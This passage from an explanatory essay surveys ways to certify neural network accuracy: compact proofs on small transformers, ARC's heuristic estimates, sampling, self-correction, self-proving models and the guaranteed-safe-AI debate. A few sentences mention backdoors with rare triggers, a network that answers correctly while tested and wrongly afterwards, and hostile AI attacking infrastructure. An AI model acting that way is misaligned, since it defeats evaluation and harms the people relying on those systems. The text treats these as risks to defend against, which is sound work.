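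Another technique tightens bounds that are loose because they take the worst case of each term separately. Suppose a lead is the sum of two terms that depend on the same number. For one value of that number the terms are 10 and −10, and for another they are both 0. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −10. Moving the part that depends on the shared number from one term to the other before taking the minimums makes the 10 and −10 cancel, which raises the bound to 0. In practice the terms also depend on other numbers, so the computation moves an average and bounds what is left.

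The best sub-cubic approach in the main results gives an average bound of 70.2% with about 2²¹ FLOPs, one sixteenth as many as the cubic proof uses. Without the averaging technique, the bound falls to 34.9%. For K = 20, the best bound of this type is 56.1%.

### Why small errors become large ones

To shorten the proofs further, Gross and colleagues used a simpler description of attention. The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it can attend to. This table is the product of four matrices built from the network's weights.

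The table is very close to *rank one*, meaning that each entry is nearly the product of one value for its row and one value for its column. The row values are almost constant, and the column values rise with the size of the number. We can measure how close the table is to rank one by splitting it into rank-one parts and comparing their sizes, called singular values. The largest is about 7,800 and the second largest is about 13, so the 128 row and column values describe almost everything in the table's 4,096 entries.

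A proof also has to bound the part that this description leaves out. Multiplying the four matrices and inspecting the result would work, but a shorter proof is meant to avoid that computation. The alternative is to remove the main pattern from each matrix, bound what remains in each one separately, and combine the bounds.

In the network studied in detail, the remainders look like random noise. The next table gives several bounds on how much their product could change the difference between two attention scores in the same row. In these units, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7.

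| Method | Possible change in the difference | Equivalent change in a number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply three, then bound the last step | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Bound every step, multiplying no matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms (the root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 | 400 |

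The true effect, shown in the first row, is too small to reverse the order of two numbers. With a bound of 97, the proof has to allow for a number receiving as much attention as one that is 14 larger, and most of the certified accuracy is lost. Proofs that multiply three of the matrices reach an average of 67.5%, compared with 31.6% for those that multiply none.

A simpler example shows where the excess comes from. Suppose four matrices of the same sizes have random entries of +1 and −1. Each entry of their product is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each +1 or −1. Most of these cancel, so the typical total is about 181, but someone who knows only the sizes of the entries has to allow for a total of 32,768. One more 32-by-32 matrix would increase the typical total by a factor of 5.7 and the worst case by a factor of 32, so a worst-case bound exaggerates the error more as the chain of multiplications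 gets longer.

Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and therefore no short proof that they do. The bounds improve when the errors are smaller. Among proofs of the same length that use the rank-one description, bounds tend to be tighter for networks whose attention tables are closer to rank one.

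The method still has other major limitations. Some of the variants that need the least computation prove an accuracy of only 0.00034%, or about 57 of 16.8 million inputs. There are also 57 sequences that just repeat a single number of 7 or more, and these are presumably the easiest to certify. Simplifying the attention calculation doesn't noticeably reduce the total computation at this network size. All of the sub-cubic proofs in the main results take about 2²¹ or 2²² FLOPs, so the saving would matter only for larger networks. Gross and colleagues also found no comparable shortcut for the part of the network that copies numbers to the output.

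### Estimating the errors instead of bounding them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded this work. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* draws on it to argue that proven guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run, because a proof has to account for every way parts of a network might interact. ARC instead estimated the accuracy of the Max-of-K network, using a calculation that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst about them. The estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

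These accuracy estimates, like ARC's estimates of rare failures, are not proven bounds. The calculation assumes the unexplained parts of the network are unrelated unless someone has found a connection, so the true accuracy may be lower than the estimate.

A small example from ARC shows how such an estimate can go wrong. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Someone who notices only that the final gate is an OR would estimate that the output is true 75% of the time, as it would be for random inputs to that gate. Noticing a pattern in the NOT gates raises the estimate to 78%. Closer inspection shows that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half, which proves that the output is always true. Someone who had found only the first two patterns would have had no way of knowing, without running the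 circuit, that their estimates were more than 20 percentage points too low.

ARC proposes to compare explanations by their total "surprise", measured in bits, which is the number of coincidences an explanation relies on plus the improbability of the observed behaviour given the explanation. With no explanation, the circuit's behaviour has a surprise of 256 bits. Noticing the OR gate reduces this to about 107 bits, and the full explanation reduces it to 23. The two parts of the total correspond roughly to a proof's length and the tightness of its bound. A low total suggests that an explanation has captured most of the structure, but it doesn't bound the estimate's error.

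Gross and colleagues don't entirely disagree. They suggest moving from worst-case assumptions to estimates of typical behaviour as one possible way around compounding errors.

### Modular addition

The Max-of-K networks have no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers of ReLU neurons found in most transformers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that has an MLP and adds two numbers modulo 59, like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. There are only 3,481 possible inputs, so running them all is easy, but they wanted to find out whether someone who understands the neurons can bound their output without doing so.

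Earlier researchers had found that these networks represent numbers as waves. For inputs a and b, the score of a possible answer c includes terms of the form cos(k(a + b − c)), which are highest when c is the correct sum. They had not explained how the neurons produce these waves. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c)),

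where φ runs over a full circle from −π to π. Each neuron corresponds to one angle φ and contributes the area of a thin rectangle under the curve, and adding up the neurons gives approximately the whole area.

A standard argument about numerical integration can therefore bound the error. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to handle exactly, and a part that depends on an absolute value. For the second part, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so its height within a rectangle can't differ much from its height at the neuron's angle. For one of the wave frequencies, neighbouring angles are on average 0.054 radians apart. If they were evenly spaced, the total error would be at most π × 0.054, or about 0.17, while the area can be as large as 4/3. The real spacing is uneven, so the bound is looser.

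Calculating this bound takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible values, and doesn't require a run for every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues report non-vacuous bounds, meaning the possible error is smaller than the typical size of the integral. But they bound the error in the MLP's output, not the network's accuracy. Proving a bound on accuracy would also require bounding the errors elsewhere in the network and showing that all the errors together are too small to change the answer.

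A more recent theorem, in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), does reach a conclusion about accuracy, but for idealised networks whose weights follow exact square or cosine waves. The accuracy of these networks on modular addition almost surely becomes perfect as the number of neurons grows without limit. A trained network has finitely many neurons and its weights follow such waves only approximately, so the theorem alone guarantees nothing about its accuracy.

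### Group operations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, connected an idealised network to a trained one. Their networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. Given an ordered pair of these, the network must output the permutation that results from applying one after the other, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

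The proof has four steps:

1. Use an explanation of the trained network to build an idealised version that follows it exactly.
2. Find how far the correct answer leads the others in the idealised network. Because of its symmetry, this lead is the same for every input, so a single forward pass is enough.
3. For each input, bound how much the trained network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs where the possible reduction is smaller than the lead. The trained network must be right on all of them.

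A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. It leads to an idealised network that differs greatly from the trained one, so few inputs pass the last step.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and found, by running every input, that all were 100% accurate. The average proven bound was 50.4%, but the bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Inspection showed that the explanation fitted 55 of the networks, and their average bound was 91.7%. The other 45 contributed almost nothing to the overall average, since 55% of 91.7% is already 50.4%. Calculating the bound took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The advantage should grow for larger groups, because the computation required rises with the square of the number of permutations for the proof and with the cube for enumeration.

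The failed proofs helped identify what the explanation was missing. In some networks, for example, weights that should have been the same across many neurons varied between them. These networks also had larger weights and a higher training loss, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution.

The proofs also tested explanations more strictly than causal interventions, a more common method in which researchers alter part of a network and observe the effect on its answers. Stander and colleagues had used interventions to support a different account of these networks. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that account could not be correct, and the results still supported it. When they turned the account into a proof, the bound was 0% for every network. They caution that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof's designer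 may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether such proofs can work for much larger networks, because the proofs depend on a detailed and accurate understanding of the weights. Another difficulty is that networks trained on the same task with the same procedure can need different explanations. One explanation was enough to get useful bounds for all 151 Max-of-4 networks, but 45 of the 100 permutation networks needed a different explanation from the rest.

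## Choosing between a sample and a proof

The cubic proof guarantees that an average Max-of-4 network answers at least 95.3% of inputs correctly, and it takes about 2²⁵ FLOPs to compute. A tester could instead use those FLOPs to run the network on a random sample of about 650 inputs if the program computes scores at all four positions, or about 1,300 if it skips the three that don't matter.

### The same computation, spent on a sample

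An average network gets about one in 1,000 random inputs wrong. Finding one error in 1,000 random tests gives a 95% confidence lower bound of about 99.5% on accuracy. The true average accuracy is 99.92%, so the sampled bound is about 0.4 points too low and the proven bound is 4.6 points too low.

The proven bound is certain, but that certainty adds very little here. A network with an accuracy below 95.3% would have less than a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of making at most one error in 1,000 tests, and a mistake in the code that computes the proof is far more likely than that. For 95% confidence, a tester can establish the same 95.3% bound with 63 correct answers in a row, using about a tenth of the proof's FLOPs.

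The gap between the sampled and proven bounds is wider for longer sequences. For K = 20, the 2²⁹ FLOPs used by the proof are enough for at least 1,800 forward passes. A network of average accuracy would make about nine errors in that many passes, which gives a sampled lower bound of 99.1% on accuracy, compared with the proven bound of 88.4%.

The comparison depends on how many FLOPs a forward pass takes. If the higher published figure for enumeration were right, 2²⁵ FLOPs would be enough for only four passes, and four correct answers give a lower bound of 47% on accuracy. A direct count doesn't support that figure.

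For K = 5 and above, Gross and colleagues themselves used importance sampling to estimate the true accuracies. They wanted to know whether formal reasoning about a network can take less computation than running every input, and chose a very simple task to find out. They were not looking for the most efficient way to measure accuracy. Someone who only needs the average accuracy on a known distribution should use a sample.

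### When a proof adds something

Users or attackers may supply quite different inputs from those in a sample. Because the proofs of Gross and colleagues bound the accuracy on each group of inputs separately, they also give a bound for any other distribution D′ over the same inputs:

accuracy under D′ ≥ D′(G₁) × b₁ + D′(G₂) × b₂ + …

Here D′(G₁) is the probability of the first group under D′, and b₁ is the proven bound for that group. Each bound must hold however D′ weights the inputs within the group. The cubic proof meets this condition because it either certifies an input as correct or counts it as wrong. The bound under D′ is then the probability that D′ assigns to the certified inputs.

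A mild change in the distribution is still no reason to prefer the proof. If D′ makes no input more than twice as likely as before, the 4.7% of inputs without a certificate have a probability of at most 9.4%, so the proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 90.6%. The sample limits the share of wrong inputs to about 0.5%, which can likewise at most double to about 1%, leaving an accuracy of at least about 99%.

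The proof has an advantage over a sample of 1,000 inputs when someone needs to know *which* inputs are safe, because only the proof can be used to filter them. An operator could store the cubic proof's 179,000 test results in about 22 kilobytes, look up each incoming sequence, and reject any that the proof doesn't certify. If all sequences are equally likely, this rejects 4.7% of them. The network is always right on the rest, at least in exact arithmetic, even if an attacker chooses them.

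A proof can also help when the tolerable failure rate is too low to test. One of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks needs roughly 26,000 FLOPs per forward pass. On a processor that sustains ten billion FLOPs per second, a tester would need just over two hours to rule out a failure probability above one in a billion, but about 250 years for one in 10¹⁵. The winning verifier in the 2026 competition, running on faster hardware, often settled a claim about these networks in about two seconds, and a proven claim rules out all failures in the region. A loose bound on average accuracy doesn't help here, because an accuracy of at least 95.3% still allows one failure in every 21 inputs.

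Some arguments need a worst-case claim as a premise. Suppose a network steers a machine and makes ten decisions a second. If a proof shows that the network's decision in any state of a safe set S keeps the machine in S, then by induction the machine never leaves S, as long as the proof's model of how the machine moves is right. A low failure rate can't replace this premise. At one independent failure per million decisions, the chance of at least one failure within 28 hours is 63%. The network's decisions also determine which states come next, so the machine may drift into states that were rare in the test.

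Finally, researchers may want to know why a network is accurate. Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters that someone would still have to fill in by observation. Enumeration leaves 2³⁰ of these, the 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and some of the shorter proofs leave 2¹².

The proofs by Gross and colleagues confirmed details of the explanation. For example, replacing the direct effect of the last number with its average hardly changed the bound, so this effect depends little on which number comes last. But the researchers acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The failed proofs for the permutation networks were more informative. They showed that some of these networks needed a different explanation, which testing the networks' answers could not have shown because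 the answers were all correct.

### Correcting answers with random queries

Many users need only the answer in front of them to be right, not a guarantee about a whole network. For some tasks, a small program can ensure that the answer is right without examining the weights.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced one such method, self-correction, in 1990 for ordinary programs that are usually right. Suppose a network multiplies two numbers modulo R, meaning that it gives the remainder after dividing their product by R. It is right on 99.9% of all pairs of inputs. To multiply x and y reliably:

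1. Pick a random number x₁ from 0 to R − 1 and set x₂ = x − x₁, modulo R. Split y into y₁ and y₂ in the same way.
2. Ask the network for the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂.
3. Add the four answers, modulo R. If all four are right, the total is (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) = xy.
4. Repeat this for 11 rounds with new random numbers, and take the most common total.

For example, let R = 97, x = 20 and y = 30. If the random numbers are x₁ = 53 and y₁ = 71, then x₂ = 64 and y₂ = 56. Modulo 97, the four products are 77, 58, 82 and 92. They add up to 309, which is 18 modulo 97, the same as 20 × 30 = 600.

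Each query on its own is a uniformly random pair, whatever x and y are, so it has a 0.1% chance of getting a wrong answer. A round of four queries therefore has at most a 0.4% chance of including a wrong answer. The final answer can be wrong only if at least 6 of the 11 rounds are wrong. There are 462 ways to choose 6 rounds from 11, so the probability of this is at most about 462 × 0.004⁶, or 2 × 10⁻¹².

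That limit of under 10⁻¹¹ holds for every pair x and y, even though it is derived from an average-case guarantee. A tester can support the 99.9% figure at 95% confidence by running 3,000 tests without a failure. After that, each answer takes 44 forward passes. The method also protects against backdoors with rare triggers, because an attacker who chooses x and y has no influence on the random queries. It requires a fixed network, because one that remembered earlier queries could answer correctly during the test and incorrectly afterwards.

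Few tasks can be broken into random pieces like this. For Max-of-K, a user could run the network on several shuffles of the sequence and take a vote, but every shuffle contains the same numbers. If the network is wrong on every ordering of 49, 49, 49, 50, the vote will be wrong too.

### Models that prove their answers

Amit and colleagues instead train a model to supply a proof with each answer, which a simple program then checks. They tested this on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 36 the answer is 12, and the proof is the pair 1 and −2, because 84 × 1 + 36 × (−2) = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 must also divide this sum, which is 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. The checker only has to confirm the sum and that 12 divides both numbers, and no proof can make it accept a wrong answer.

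They trained small transformers with 6.3 million weights in several ways:

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the checker's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

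With the last method, the checker would accept about 960 answers out of 1,000, all of them correct. It would reject the 14 wrong answers along with 26 correct ones whose proofs failed. The user gives up 1.2 points of accuracy but knows which 4% of the inputs have to be handled some other way.

This arrangement also makes accuracy easier to measure. If the checker accepts a share β of the model's answers and accepts any given incorrect answer with probability at most s, the model's accuracy is at least β − s. A tester can estimate β from a random sample without knowing any of the correct answers.

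### Why most open-ended tasks don't allow this

In principle, proofs of this kind exist for a wide range of problems, including every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. But someone first has to define the correct answer exactly, and producing the proof may take an impractical amount of computation. The methods of Amit and colleagues also require a separate model and hand-written checker for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that related work relies on hand-written checkers too, and tries to train the checker instead.

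Nobody knows how to write a program that decides whether medical advice is sound or a summary is fair. A language model can judge such answers, but its judgments come with no guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that a model near the limit of its competence may reject valid arguments or miss flawed ones. The paper therefore claims no formal guarantee and examines only whether questioning by a second model helps separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice.

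Human checkers raise a similar problem, because classical theory assumes that the checker carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an earlier analysis of people questioning language models assumed an idealised checker and independent rounds of questioning. If a person misses a flaw 10% of the time, three independent rounds reduce the chance of missing it to 0.1%, but the chance stays at 10% if the person has the same blind spot in every round.

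### The dispute over proofs for large models

Researchers disagree about whether proofs can ever make large, general-purpose models safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for trying, because highly autonomous systems, and systems in safety-critical uses, need quantitative guarantees that testing can't provide. In its approach, a world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and argues that verification that falls short of a full proof would still be worthwhile.

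ARC considers such proofs unworkable for large networks, both because worst-case errors build up and because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, the digits of π look random, so one would expect a tenth of them to be zeros, but nobody has yet proved this. Neural networks raise the same difficulty. If one neuron in an image classifier detects curves and passes its signal to another, a proof about the second neuron has to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal. Researchers usually assume there is no such neuron unless somebody finds one. Better theorem-proving won't solve this problem if no short proof exists.

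Another objection is that even with a proof, someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes this argument. The speaker would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. The talk criticizes a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove their products safe for humans, which would require far more knowledge of biology than anyone has. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that even with complete rules for physics, chemistry and biology, software could rarely get accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

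Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the DNA proposal, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be provably safe. His main aim is to protect infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and computer hardware, from attacks by AI. An untrusted AI could also supply a design or code with a proof that it meets a stated goal, and a simple trusted program could check the proof before anyone used the design or code. This is the approach of self-proving models on a much larger scale, and it needs no proof about the AI's weights.

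Another commenter agreed that a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but said it is much harder even to state that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests. Others objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure outside the protected systems.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark describes another option. An automated method extracted the algorithm a network had learned, rewrote it as a Python program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof covers only the program, so a user who wants the guarantee has to run the program instead of the network, or prove that the two always agree.

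Developments since then support parts of both positions. In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026. AI has since solved long-standing open problems, and computers can check some of the proofs. It also makes verification tools such as Vibecheck faster to build.

Proofs about a network's weights have advanced much less. Small vision transformers are still difficult for even the best verifier, and the compact proofs of accuracy cover only small networks trained on mathematical tasks. ARC's doubts about proofs for large networks still look justified, while Omohundro's plan for purpose-built software has become more practical. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't help someone who can't yet define the harm they want to rule out.

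### A decision procedure

1. **Write down the specification, and decide which inputs matter.** If nobody can say exactly what counts as a failure, work on that first. A more precise test or a longer proof won't help.
2. **If there are few enough inputs, run them all.** This settles the average and the worst case together.
3. **If only the average matters and you can draw inputs from the real distribution, use a random sample.** Report an exact interval.
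4. **If each answer matters and a program can check it, check it.** If the task can be broken into random queries, use self-correction.
5. **If a failure must be rarer than your tests can show, an attacker chooses the inputs, or a larger argument needs a claim about every input, try to prove a worst-case claim.** Make sure the region covers the inputs you expect. If the verifier finds a counterexample or can't decide, retrain the network, or shrink the region and block inputs outside it.
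6. **If you want to know why the network works, try a compact proof on a small version of it.** A poor bound may show where the explanation is incomplete.
7. **If none of these gives the guarantee you need, look for failures with importance sampling and red teams, but don't treat a clean result as proof of safety.** Limit what the network can do, so that a failure you missed would be tolerable.
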